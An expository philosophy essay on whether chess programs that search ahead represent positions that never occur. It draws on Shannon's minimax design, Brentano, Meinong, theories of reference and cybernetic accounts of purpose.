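# Do programs that look ahead represent futures that do not exist?

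## What does a program do when it looks ahead, and what is the puzzle?

A program looks ahead when it chooses an action by working out what would follow from each alternative. A chess program that does this builds, in the computer's memory, descriptions of positions that have not arisen on the board, far more than any game could contain. Philosophers use the word intentionality for the property of being about, or directed at, something, as a belief can be about Paris and a map about Chicago. It is not obvious that a program's descriptions of unplayed positions have this property. It is also unclear what they could be about, since most of these positions never arise.

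### One step of game search

Claude Shannon (1950) described a design for a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. In his design, a position includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The machine stores the arrangement as a sequence of 64 numbers, one for each square. An empty square is 0, and White's pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king are numbered 1 to 6. Black's pieces have the corresponding negative numbers. Another number, +1 or −1, indicates whose turn it is.

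Six small routines use this data structure to list the moves open to each type of piece, and another combines their output into a list of all legal moves. A separate routine takes a position and a move and produces the resulting position. It puts a 0 on the square the piece leaves, writes the piece's number on the square where it arrives, and flips the sign of the number for the side to move, all without changing the real board. The legal-move routine also depends on this step, because it tests whether a move would leave the mover's own king in check by making the move in memory and inspecting the result. The machine therefore builds some positions that the rules forbid.

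The program then scores a position with an evaluation function, a rough substitute for all the play beyond the point where the search stops. Shannon's sample formula gives a side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the other side's total, calculated the same way. An exact evaluation would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost, but to compute it the machine would have to follow every line to the end of the game, about $10^{120}$ lines by Shannon's estimate.

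What remains is to get from scores to a move. If P is the current position, M<sub>i</sub> a move by the program and M<sub>ij</sub> a reply by the opponent, the program picks the M<sub>i</sub> that gives

$$\max_i \, \min_j \, f(M_{ij}M_iP)$$

where f is the evaluation function. This is minimax. The opponent chooses second and, on the assumption built into the formula, chooses the reply that is worst for the program, so each of the program's moves is worth only the lowest score among the replies to it.

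In a small example tree, the program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the program.

| Program's move | Scores after the two replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 and 9 | 2 |

The program plays A. The 9 makes no difference, because B would still be worth 2 with a 900 in its place. Shannon's illustration has three moves with three replies each. The lowest scores for the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the move worth +1.

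Real searches are much bigger. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side requires about a billion evaluations, and the game can follow at most one of those billion lines. Shannon estimated that the machine needed to hold only three positions at a time, and about 3,000 bits of working memory in total, so it keeps a hypothetical position for only about as long as it takes to score it.

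Programmers have two ways of producing these short-lived positions. In TalkChess' *undo move vs. Position Cloning*, a forum discussion among chess programmers, the developer of the Chesley engine gives code that copies the current position, applies a move to the copy, searches from there and discards the copy. The older method, described in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Unmake Move*, keeps a single board in memory, changes it, searches, and then reverses the change. During the search, the numbers that had recorded the actual game record a position the game has not reached. The board's contents alone may not show whether the position is the actual one or one being searched, because that depends on how far the search has got.

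The natural explanation for why the program did not play B is that B allows a reply that leads to a position worth 2. Call that position Q. Q explains the program's choice of A, and because of that choice, Q never occurs (unless the game later reaches the same arrangement by another route). Q doesn't occur because its score is low. If Q had scored 4, B would have been worth 4, the program would have played B, and an opponent who replied as the formula assumes would have brought about Q.

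An engineer may object that Q had no effect on the search and that an array of numbers did. Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes a representational vehicle, which is a physical state with causal powers, from the content it carries. The vehicle for Q existed and affected the search as any other physical state would, so an unrealised position did not have to reach back in time to influence the program. The ordinary explanation is still odd, because people who explain why this array counted against B usually mention more than its bits. They say that it describes a position that would be bad for the program, yet no such position occurs in the game.

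### Thinking of what does not exist

Philosophers noticed this difficulty in human thought long before anyone built a chess program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about, or to stand for, things, properties and states of affairs. Intentionality in this sense does not mean acting on purpose. An intention to castle has it, but so do a fear of losing the queen and a memory of last week's game. It also differs from intensionality with an "s", a logical feature of words and sentences. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals but differ in intension.

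Franz Brentano, who brought the notion into modern discussion, wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has an object within itself, such as what is loved in love or what is affirmed or denied in judgement. He called this "intentional inexistence". Later readers, including Dennett and Haugeland (1987) in *Intentionality*, have often taken the phrase to refer to things that do not exist. Tim Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that this misreads the text, because the "in" of "inexistence" means that the object exists in the mental act. In 1874 Brentano held that science, psychology included, studies only appearances such as colours and sounds, which depend on the mind. On that view, thoughts of Paris and thoughts of Pegasus both have as their object an appearance within the act of thinking, so the fact that Pegasus does not exist poses no special problem.

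The problem appeared when Brentano changed his mind. In an appendix of 1911, he allowed that thoughts are directed at things and not at appearances inside the thinker, and he compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist. But if someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist, and "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". Brentano concluded that thinking might be only "quasi-relational". Crane remarks that this label does little more than draw attention to what needs explaining. Thinking of something looks like a relation between a thinker and a thing, and a relation needs both of its terms to exist, yet people often think of things that do not exist.

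Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a person who wants a two-ton diamond, although no such diamond exists or ever will. They deny that the object of the desire is the idea of the diamond, which does exist, because the person already has the idea and still wants the diamond. A similar problem arises if we say that the chess program's evaluation is about the array for Q, which exists in memory. When a chess player agrees that Q is bad for the program, the player is criticising a position on the board, perhaps one with a rook lost, not the numbers in the array.

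It is also not enough to say that such states are about nothing. As Dennett and Haugeland point out, belief in Poseidon and belief in Santa Claus are different beliefs, though neither exists. Similarly, neither of the two positions under B in the tree occurs, but the program still has to distinguish them. If it replaced the position worth 2 with the one worth 9, it would assign B a value of 9 and play it.

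Brentano held that only minds have intentionality, so on his view a chess program has none. But the difficulty about missing objects arises whether or not he was right. An architect's drawing of a house that is never built may get its subject entirely from the architect, and we can still ask what it is a drawing of.

### Content, referent, target and functional role

The phrase "what it is about" can mean several things, which differ in a case like Q. Crane reports that Brentano's student Kasimir Twardowski already wanted to separate the content of a thought, which belongs to the thought itself, from its object. In current usage, the content of a representation is the way it presents things as being, or what would have to be true for it to be accurate. The content of the array for Q is that a White king is on this square, a Black rook is on that one, it is White's turn to move, and so on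 for the rest of the board.

A referent is the actual thing, if any, that a representation picks out. The referent of the array for the current position is the position in the game now under way. The array for Q has the same kind of content but no obvious referent. The puzzle arises partly because "position" can mean either an arrangement that many games might share or the state of one particular game at one moment. Shannon's definition, a list of data, fits the first meaning more easily.

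The term *target* comes from Robert Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), which also introduces it with a chess machine. A representation's target is what it has the function of representing on a given occasion, whether or not its content fits. Shannon's move-making routine removes a captured piece only by writing the capturing piece's number over it on the square of arrival. His outline leaves out the *en passant* rule, under which a pawn captures another pawn that stands beside it and not on the square of arrival. Suppose a programmer adds *en passant* captures to the list of moves but forgets to change the move-making routine. The array built for the position after B and an *en passant* reply will still show the captured pawn, so its content doesn't fit its target, which is the position without the pawn.

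Cummins calls such a mismatch error, which he distinguishes from falsehood. A correctly built array for Q contains no error, even though no board ever matches it, because Q is what the search needed to represent at that stage. An array that matched the real board at that moment instead of Q would be an error. Cummins adds that applying a representation to a target has its own content. The array by itself presents an arrangement of pieces, but using it at that point in the search amounts to claiming that this arrangement is the position after B and the reply. That claim can be correct even if nobody ever plays B.

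An internal state's functional role is what typically produces it, what it does to other states, and what behaviour it leads to. The program produces the array for Q by applying two hypothetical moves, B and then the opponent's reply, to the current position. The array leads to a score of 2, the score sets the value of B, and that value keeps the program from playing B. The array for the current position has a different role because the moves actually played produce it and the search starts from it. The same 64 numbers could have either role, at different times or in different games.

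Not everyone accepts this division. Cummins holds that a structure represents whatever shares its structure, and that a system's use of it determines only the target. Ruth Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, objects that shared structure is too easy to find. Until something fixes which parts and relations count, and what corresponds to what, a data structure could represent any chess position on a suitable reading. On her own theory, the reading depends on how the part of the system that uses the structure was meant to use it. Shannon's program gives her objection some support, since a 3 on a square stands for a bishop at least partly because it calls up the routine that lists diagonal moves. Millikan also rejects Cummins's view that content comes before a role in belief or desire. She thinks some of the disagreement is only about the word "representation".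 But if she is right about the rest, content cannot be determined independently of target and functional role, and a theory that distinguishes the four terms still has to explain how they are related.

### Four questions in one

Q raises several puzzles, and an answer to one may leave the others open. One is whether the array for Q refers to anything. It might refer to an abstract arrangement of pieces, or to a way the game could have gone. It might also refer to nothing, in which case its content cannot depend on a referent.

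Then something has to make the array a description of Q rather than of some other position or of nothing. Many philosophers give a causal answer for everyday concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives an example in which a person's concept picks out horses because encounters with horses produced it. Q never happened, so it cannot have caused anything. Whatever makes the array describe Q must be among things that did exist, such as the program's rules, the current position, the search's use of the array, or the programmers' plans.

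That last possibility raises the question of whose content it is. Dennett and Haugeland describe a widely shared view that a chess computer has states about the current position and processes about possible continuations, but only in a derived way. On this view, the computer is like an encyclopedia, which is about its subjects only because people made it and use it for their own ends. They call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

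A final question is whether a program that represents futures therefore has a mind. Brentano held that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality. If he was right, and if the program's arrays have intentionality of their own, then the program has mental states. Someone who finds that absurd can deny that the arrays have intentionality of their own or reject Brentano's claim. Even if the arrays have content, it does not follow that the program believes B is the worse move or wants to avoid Q, because believing and wanting may require much more than a low number that keeps a move from being played.

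## Is there anything for a representation of an unrealised position to refer to?

Q is the position worth 2 that kept the program from playing B in the two-move tree. Suppose no board ever shows that arrangement, in this game or any other. The array for Q might refer to the event of this game reaching Q, on this board, a minute from now. But the program plays A, so there is no such event. The array might instead refer to the arrangement, which any number of games could reach by different moves. Or it might refer to nothing, although it still has accuracy conditions, since only some boards would match it.

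The event is a natural candidate, because the program searches in order to choose a move in this game. But the game can follow at most one line of the search, so on this reading a few of the arrays refer to events and the rest refer to nothing, even though the program builds, scores and discards them all in the same way. Which arrays refer also depends on the move the program then chooses. With a slightly different evaluation function, the program would have played B, and the same 64 numbers would have referred to an event.

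Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, discuss this difficulty for human thought in a dialogue between three invented philosophers. Concretus defends the Naive View, on which thinking about something is a relation to that ordinary thing. Abstractus replies with the "inventory problem", that there are too few ordinary things for this to work, since people think about Santa Claus and hallucinate full beer bottles. If Concretus says that such thoughts have no content, then thoughts about different missing things, such as Poseidon and Santa Claus, would not differ. Concretus also suggests that thoughts about real things have ordinary objects and the others have something else. Abstractus calls this ad hoc, because both kinds of thought play the same part in inference and behaviour. That claim rests partly on introspection when it is made about people, but anyone can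 read a chess program's code and see that the same routines handle the arrays for actual and unrealised positions.

### Objects that do not exist

The philosopher Alexius Meinong accepted that every mental state has an object and concluded that some objects do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006), he held that an object can have properties whether or not it exists, so the golden mountain is golden and is a mountain. On his original theory, there is an object for every set of properties. Meinong was writing about minds, but if there are such objects, a program's arrays could presumably stand for them too.

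On this theory, there is an object with exactly the features listed in the array for Q. It has a Black rook where the array has one, and it is distinct from the position worth 9. A chess player who says that the position after B and this reply is bad for the program is saying something true about this object.

The word "exactly" creates a problem, however, because the array leaves out whether the pieces are wooden or plastic, how big the board is, and much else. Meinong held that every existing object has infinitely many properties, and that an object with only a few is incomplete and cannot exist. So the incomplete object for Q could not have existed even if the program had played B. The same is true of the object for the position the program expects after A. Even if the opponent replies as expected, the resulting board is complete, so it is not the object the array stood for.

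If a Meinongian chooses a complete object that does not exist as the referent, nothing in the program favours a wooden Q over a plastic one, or a Q reached at noon over one reached a second later. Sandgren (2021) argues more generally in *Turning Aboutness About* that adding non-existent, abstract or merely possible objects gives empty thoughts something to be about, but makes it harder to explain why a thought is about one such object and not another, especially as none of them has any causal contact with the thinker. The objection is strong against reference to unrealised events but weaker against reference to arrangements, because only one arrangement fits everything in the array once we know how to read it.

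Bertrand Russell raised a different objection to the theory that there is an object for every set of properties. If existence is a property, the theory implies that there is an object that is golden, a mountain and existent, but no golden mountain exists. The philosopher Terence Parsons later repaired the theory by separating "nuclear" properties, which determine which object something is, from "extranuclear" ones, such as existence, which do not. Chess programs work in a similar way, since none of the 64 numbers that represent a position indicates whether it has arisen.

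Hirst (1991), a computer scientist, wanted a formal language for AI systems that interpret ordinary text, and turned to Parsons in *Existence assumptions in knowledge representation* because that text often mentions things that do not happen, such as a cancelled lecture, an averted strike, or the explosion that a steam-release valve prevents. The usual method, due to Russell and W. V. Quine, is to paraphrase sentences so that they no longer refer to things that do not exist. "My dragon likes baklava" becomes "there is something that is my dragon and likes baklava", which is false because there are no dragons. Hirst points out that "my dragon doesn't like baklava" is then false as well.

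The same thing happens with Q if "position" means an event. The sentence "There is exactly one position that arises from B and this reply, and it is bad for the program" is false, and it is still false if we replace "bad" with "good", but the program's choice depends on the difference between the two. Hirst's examples are good evidence that a formal language for everyday reasoning needs variables that range over unrealised things. They are weaker evidence that there are such things, because a programmer can write a variable for a dragon without believing in dragons.

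A conditional works better than Russell's paraphrase. "If the program played B and the opponent made this reply, the resulting position would be bad for the program" is true, and its truth depends on the rules of chess and the current position, not on a non-existent event.

### Arrangements and possible worlds

If Q is an arrangement, it may exist even though nobody ever plays it. Shannon's code allows 13 values on each of 64 squares, which gives $13^{64}$ sequences, or about $2 \times 10^{71}$. Anyone who thinks numbers and sequences exist already accepts all of these, including the one for Q. Q itself is the structure that every adequate code for the position has in common, not the sequence, since another program could use different numbers for the same position.

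Bourget and Mendelovici's Abstractus gives an answer of this kind for thought in general. On the Abstract Contents View, thinking is a relation to abstract things that exist outside space and time, whether or not anyone thinks of them. The third character, Mentalicus, objects that many people will accept abstract properties that something has, but not ones that nothing has. The hardest to accept are properties with no simpler parts, such as redness as we experience it, if nothing in the world is red in that sense. Q is easier to accept because, although no board ever shows it, it is only a new combination of the kinds of rook and king placements that boards have shown.

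People invented chess, which raises the question of whether its positions existed before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about fictional characters, in which some philosophers hold that authors select abstract objects that were always there, and others that authors create them. Perhaps the pattern of pieces in Q is as old as arithmetic, while whether a pattern is checkmate depends on rules that people made. In either case, Q exists once there are rules, even if no one ever plays it.

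It may seem strange that something outside space could have a rook on one of its squares. Meinong's student Ernst Mally suggested that a property can "determine" an abstract object without the object having that property in the ordinary way. Edward Zalta later developed this idea under the name "encoding", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality. On this view, Q encodes the property of having a rook on that square, but only a physical board could actually have one there.

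Concretus has a better objection, which is that someone who wants a beer wants something concrete, and an abstract object would not satisfy the desire. Similarly, nobody can prevent an abstract arrangement from existing, so the arrangement cannot be what the program prevents by choosing A. Abstractus answers that the person desires to have a concrete beer. Concreteness is part of the content of the desire, so only a real beer can satisfy it. This answer works for the program too. The low score counts against this game reaching Q. "This game" refers to something actual and "Q" refers to an arrangement, and we need no further object for the event that would have been the game reaching Q.

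The array might also refer to a way the game could have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Objects* (2005) distinguishes possibilist and actualist theories of possible worlds. Possibilists hold that there are worlds besides the actual one, and in some of them a board shows Q. There would be a great many such boards, so Sandgren's objection applies again. Actualists hold that a possible world is something in the actual world that represents a way things could be, such as a complete and consistent set of propositions. This avoids the extra boards, but it explains one representation with another, and we can ask what makes the second one represent Q. Possible games also don't include the illegal positions that Shannon's program builds when it tests for check, though these positions are arrangements like any others.

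### Being about something without a relation

Mentalicus thinks that Concretus and Abstractus both mistakenly treat content as something outside the mind, and so must explain how the mind grasps it. Mentalicus defends the Aspect View, on which content is a feature of the mental state itself. Thinking of Pegasus would then be rather like dancing a waltz, which requires a dancer who moves in a certain way but no separate object called a waltz. If the array for Q is like this, being a representation of Q is just a feature of the array, and the array can have that feature even though Q never occurs.

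Abstractus raises the "many-property problem" against some versions of this view. Someone who sees a blue triangle next to a red square and someone who sees a blue square next to a red triangle both represent blue, red, a triangle and a square, but they see different things. Mentalicus replies that every theory has to explain how the parts of a content fit together. For a chess program, the explanation is unusually simple. A White rook on a1 and a Black rook on h8 involve the same pieces and squares as a Black rook on a1 and a White rook on h8, but the place of each rook's number in the sequence ties that rook to its square.

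It is less clear how a feature of an internal state could be true or false of anything outside it. Mentalicus distinguishes the *cognitive role* of content, its part in inference and behaviour, from its *alethic role*, which is to set the conditions the world must meet for the content to be true. One could occur without the other. Mentalicus thinks most contents get their truth conditions because the thinker accepts certain standards for them. A minimax program does not obviously accept any standards, though its programmers do. All three characters are also drawn to the idea that intentionality, when it doesn't derive from anything else, is consciousness, although they allow that their views don't require this idea. The dialogue shows how content might lack an object, but it is not evidence that a chess program has content.

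Sandgren's own account does not depend on consciousness. He borrows Peter Geach's image of several archers aiming at the same point although there is nothing there to hit. He proposes that a representation is about something because it shares a focus with other representations, and he distinguishes this from reference. He illustrates the idea with a simple causal theory that he does not accept. On that theory, if two villagers read the same false newspaper report about a witch, their beliefs are about the same witch because both come from the report. Similarly, if two copies of a chess program analysed one game and each built an array for Q, the two arrays would share a focus even though no board ever showed Q.

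In a large search, however, many arrays have no such partner. Sandgren considers a person who has the only representation of a certain horse, and answers that whoever describes the case supplies a second representation. He adds that the person's belief would guide behaviour in the same way without the second representation. If we say the same about Q, the array keeps the program from playing B whether or not the array is about anything. This position is consistent, but it implies that we no longer help explain the program's choice by saying that the array is about Q.

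### Names for things to come

So far we have described Q by its squares or by the moves that lead to it. It would be harder to name the event of this game reaching Q. David Kaplan's example "Newman 1" shows why. Suppose someone introduces this name today for the first child to be born in the 22nd century. We can understand the description "the first child to be born in the 22nd century" without knowing who will fit it, or whether anyone will. But a name is supposed to stand for one particular person, and on some theories that person is part of the thought itself, or "trapped" in it, as Kaplan puts it.

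The difference appears when we consider what might have happened. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to the same individual in every possible situation, whereas many descriptions fit different individuals in different situations. "Newman 1 might have been born second" should be about one child, who would have come second if another birth had gone faster. To understand it that way, we need a particular child whom we can consider in different possible histories. Today we have only the description, which we understand just as well even if humanity dies out before the century begins and no child ever fits it.

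The event of reaching Q is a harder case for reference than Newman 1, who will probably exist one day. Suppose the program had played B and the opponent had made the crucial reply a minute later, or with the other hand. Would that have been the same event? For an actual event, we could at least begin from what happened, but the game never reached Q, so we have nothing to begin from.

Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, describes names that work entirely by description. Suppose we call the inventor of the magnifying glass "Zippy". The rule for the name is

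$$\forall x\,(\text{“Zippy” refers to } x \leftrightarrow x \text{ alone invented the magnifying glass}).$$

Segal calls this a *reference-condition*. It doesn't require contact with Zippy, or even that Zippy existed. He contrasts it with an archaeologist's use of an Egyptian priestess's name, which a chain of earlier speakers and writers connects to the priestess. No such chain can reach back to us from the 22nd century, so "Newman 1" seems to work like "Zippy", as would a name for the event of reaching Q.

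Mark Sainsbury, in his book *Reference without Referents* (2005), extends the idea of a reference condition to names in general. Barker (2007), in *Reference without Referents*, a review that shares the book's title, gives the rule for "Vulcan", a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed to exist:

$$\forall x\,(\text{“Vulcan” refers to } x \leftrightarrow x \text{ is Vulcan}).$$

This gives "Vulcan" a meaning without giving it a referent or turning it into a description. In classical logic the rule implies that "Vulcan" refers to something, so Sainsbury uses negative free logic, which allows names with no referent and counts simple sentences containing them as false. "Vulcan is rocky" is therefore false, and "Vulcan does not exist" is true because it negates the false sentence "Vulcan exists".

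Sainsbury's theory is about words, but we can write a similar rule for the array. Under this rule, the array refers to an event if and only if that event is this game's reaching Q through B and the reply. No event meets this condition, but that doesn't make the array defective. This is probably the clearest account of how a search node can have accuracy conditions but no referent.

Negative free logic brings back a familiar difficulty, though. It counts a simple sentence as false if its subject has no referent or if the referent lacks the property in question (García Ramírez 2016, *No Reference Without Referents*). If "Q" names the event, then both "Q is bad for the program" and "Q is good for the program" are false. We can again avoid this by using a conditional or by letting "Q" name the arrangement. Dumitru and Kroon (2008), in *What to Say When There Is Nothing to Talk About*, also raise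 problems for the theory, but they note that it is meant to make some sentences with empty names true, such as "Many children believe that Santa Claus will give them presents at Christmas". A sentence about how the program scored Q might be true in a similar way.

### A chess position and a cup on a shelf

Barker also doubts this logic because it seems wrong to call "The marsupial native to Australia is furry" false just because the description fits many marsupials and so fails to refer. A robot's plan usually fits too many candidates as well. Suppose a robot plans to move a cup from a table to a shelf, and its program stores the cup's intended location to within a centimetre. Countless physical states would fit the plan, including some with the handle turned slightly left or right. Chess players ignore such differences, since a board with a rook slightly off centre still shows the same position.

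The chess program and the robot also differ in what makes an outcome good or bad. Whether Black can force mate from Q follows from the arrangement and the rules, without any physical board. Whether the cup would stay on the shelf depends on its weight, the slope of the shelf and the friction between them, none of which follow from the coordinates. The robot's plan could also refer to something abstract, since coordinates are as mathematical as Shannon's 64 numbers, but whether the plan is good depends on what real cups do. It is therefore more plausible that a chess program refers to an unplayed position than that a robot refers to an unrealised state of a cup.

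The cup and the shelf, however, already exist, so the robot's plan can refer to both. Only the state of one being on the other is missing. Hirst gives an example in which even the object is missing, a sentence from assembly instructions about the two-metre model of the CN Tower that a reader will have made after putting the parts together correctly. A robot planning this job could refer to the parts but would have only a description of the model. If the robot succeeds in either task, the result fits the plan. But this doesn't show that the plan referred to that particular result in advance, because a slightly different one would have fitted equally well.

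### Strict and loose senses of "refers"

In the strict sense, which Segal uses, reference is a relation between a representation and a thing, and it holds only if both exist. In a loose sense, a representation refers if there are conditions for what would count as the thing it represents, even if nothing meets them. The main answers differ on what the array for Q has.

| Answer | Does the array refer in the strict sense? | Does it refer in the loose sense? |
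|---|---|---|
| Naive View | No, because the event never occurs | No, because there is no object to give it content |
| Meinong | No, although there is an object that does not exist | Yes |
| Abstract arrangements | Yes, to the arrangement but not to an event | Yes |
| Possible worlds | To a possible board if such boards exist; on actualist theories, at most to an actual thing that represents one | Yes |
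| Aspect View | No | Only if its content sets conditions on the world |
| Sainsbury's account, extended to arrays | No, if the condition is for an event | Yes |

The claim about arrangements has the most support of the strict claims, but it depends on abstract objects existing. In the strict sense, the robot's representation refers to the cup and the shelf but not to the planned state. The loose sense covers both cases and is enough to distinguish the position worth 2 from the one worth 9.

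## How can a present mechanism be directed at something that has not happened?

Since Q never happens, whatever directs the array at it has to lie in the present or the past. Much simpler machines raise the same difficulty. A homing torpedo turns towards a ship it has not hit, so the collision cannot cause the turn.

### Signals from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) looked for an account of purpose that would cover torpedoes as well as people. Their paper was an early statement of what Wiener later called cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They thought scientists distrusted the concept of purpose mainly because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, and they wanted to keep the concept without that requirement.

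"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A roulette wheel does not, because people build it precisely to have no purpose. Nor does a clock, which serves a purpose but does not move towards any final condition.

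What steers such a machine is negative feedback. The machine responds to its distance from the goal, the error, in a way that reduces it. Suppose a machine steers towards a light, and at each step it turns back by *k* times the angle between its heading and the light. If the error at one step is $e_n$, the next is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n.$$

With *k* at 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With *k* at 2.5, the machine overshoots by more each time, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that misses its target in this way and compare it with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

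Nothing in the calculation comes from the future, but the word "goal" is used in two senses. The goal is defined as a final condition, such as the machine's hitting the light. But the "signals from the goal" that correct the machine come from the light, which exists while the machine is steering, before any collision has happened.

The difference is hard to see while the light is shining. It is clearer in behaviour that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls predictive, such as a cat running towards the place where a mouse will be. Suppose the mouse is three metres along a wall, running at two metres a second, and the cat needs half a second to reach it. The cat should then head for the four-metre mark. If the mouse doubles back after a quarter of a second, it never reaches that mark, and the cat has been running towards a meeting that does not take place. The mouse sent signals throughout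 the chase, but none of them came from the four-metre mark.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also allow for purposeful behaviour with no feedback during the movement. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the strike. They say that reaching a goal requires signals from it "at some time", and the snake presumably saw the frog before it struck. Their other example, a machine set to hit a light it cannot detect, is harder to reconcile with this requirement because only the person who aimed the machine received a signal.

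### Taylor's criticism and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor complained that the 1943 paper's definitions were too loose. The paper defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so an object that stands still while others move around it is behaving. It also never defines "correlation". Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a wind-up toy that runs down against a table leg has reached a final condition correlated with the leg, though nobody would call the leg its goal. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless machine without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

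Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of *Philosophy of Science*, complaining that Taylor had attacked their account of purpose without giving one of his own. Taylor answered that the omission did not weaken his criticisms, but he then gave an account based on belief and desire. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat among the examples.

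Behaviour with an absent goal is easy to describe in terms of belief and desire. A man searches a drawer for his keys because he wants them and believes they are there, although they are in his car. But his belief is about keys in the drawer, and there are none. This explanation starts from states that are already directed at things, so it cannot explain how a mechanism could come to have such states. Feedback was attractive because it seemed to offer a way to explain directedness in terms of something simpler.

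Philosophers kept trying to fulfil that promise, and Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes their attempts. The usual tests are plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same state from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something pushes it off course. The mechanism that keeps the concentration of water in a mammal's blood near 90% passes both tests, because the kidneys remove water, the muscles release it, and both change their rate when the concentration drifts. Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl also passes both, because it rolls back to the bottom wherever we push it.

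The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism are independent, and both return the bob to its resting place, but adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood. Bedau concludes that such accounts fail because they try to leave out value, or whether the end state is good.

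The marble is also a problem for attempts to explain representation by feedback. It tends towards the bottom of the bowl before it gets there, and we can predict that it will end up there, but we don't need to suppose that it represents the bottom. An explanation of how a system reaches a state may not settle whether anything in the system is about that state.

### The missing goal-object

In 1958 Israel Scheffler raised what became known as the problem of the missing goal-object. Behaviour can be directed at something absent, but an absent thing can't send a signal. Suppose a torpedo's controls make it circle until its microphones pick up a sound. When no ship is in range, no ship is guiding the torpedo, but it is natural to say that it is searching for one.

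A defender of feedback can answer that the torpedo *would* home in on a ship if one came within range. This seems right, and it explains why we describe the circling as a search for a ship and not for a whale. But it makes the torpedo's behaviour directed only at ships in general, not at a particular ship. That may be an adequate account of a torpedo, but it is not adequate for a man looking for his own keys, since he would not be satisfied with someone else's.

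Avoidance is harder for the feedback account to explain than search. The torpedo lacks a target only by bad luck, and its search may end when a ship arrives. But when a program succeeds in avoiding a position Q, Q never occurs. The program also cannot wait for a signal from Q, because once the opponent's move has brought the game to Q, it is too late to avoid it.

### Causes, correlations and the future

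Causal theories of content meet the same obstacle. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) describes Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan's view that a name refers to whatever is linked to it by the right sort of causal chain, even if speakers know no description that picks the thing out. Lancaster University's *The causal-historical approach to how machine states may get meaning* gives a version for states of the mind or brain, in which a state refers to a thing if and only if the thing figures "appropriately" in the state's history. It adds that any successful version must account for reference to things that do not exist, which is "no small task in itself".

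Thoughts about things that will exist are no easier for a theory of this kind to explain. An eclipse in the next century has not caused anything yet, but astronomers can think about it and calculate when it will happen.

Informational theories, such as Fred Dretske's, seem better able to explain how a present state can be about a future event. Roughly, a state carries information about whatever it reliably goes along with, as smoke goes along with fire. Two things can go together without either causing the other if they have a common cause. A drop in air pressure, for example, moves the needle of a barometer and also brings the storm. Similarly, the motions of the earth and moon produce both the astronomer's prediction, through past observations, and the eclipse. The mouse's movement along the wall likewise leads the cat to aim for the four-metre mark, and will bring the mouse there if it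 keeps going.

This account fits successful prediction but not search. With about 30 legal moves for each side, the program builds about 900 positions by looking one move ahead for itself and one for the opponent, and the game will reach at most one of them at that point. If all were equally likely, an array's position would occur about once in 900 times. A low score weakens the connection further, because it helps keep the program from playing the move that leads to the position. The array for Q, together with its score of 2, is therefore evidence that Q will not occur. If content were just what a state indicates, the content of this array and its score would be closer to "Q will not occur" than to a description of Q.

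The array can carry information about what is possible, even though it is a poor guide to what will happen. Whenever the routines work properly and the program builds an array by applying B and then a reply, those two moves do lead to the position in the array. The current position and the rules explain both why the program builds the array and why the game could go that way. But the array's content is then something like "Q can be reached by B and this reply", and we still have to explain how Q comes into that content.

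### Familiar kinds and new combinations

One reply is to distinguish a kind of thing from its instances. A cat may never have met this mouse, but it has met others. A player who is afraid of losing her queen has lost queens before. If those past instances gave the cat's or player's current state its content, that content can also apply to a future instance that has not caused anything.

This probably explains much of ordinary thought about the future. It also explains how a person can fear a future event without that event somehow being present to them. But the explanation requires a past instance, and Q has never appeared on any board.

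The array's content can be explained as composed from the contents of its parts. Q combines familiar placements of pieces, so a description of it can work like a new sentence made of old words. The array is also more closely connected to the game than a new sentence is to its subject. The program starts from the array for the current position, and a move other than castling or an *en passant* capture changes only two squares. Two such moves therefore change at most four of the 64 numbers and leave the rest as they are in the array for the current board.

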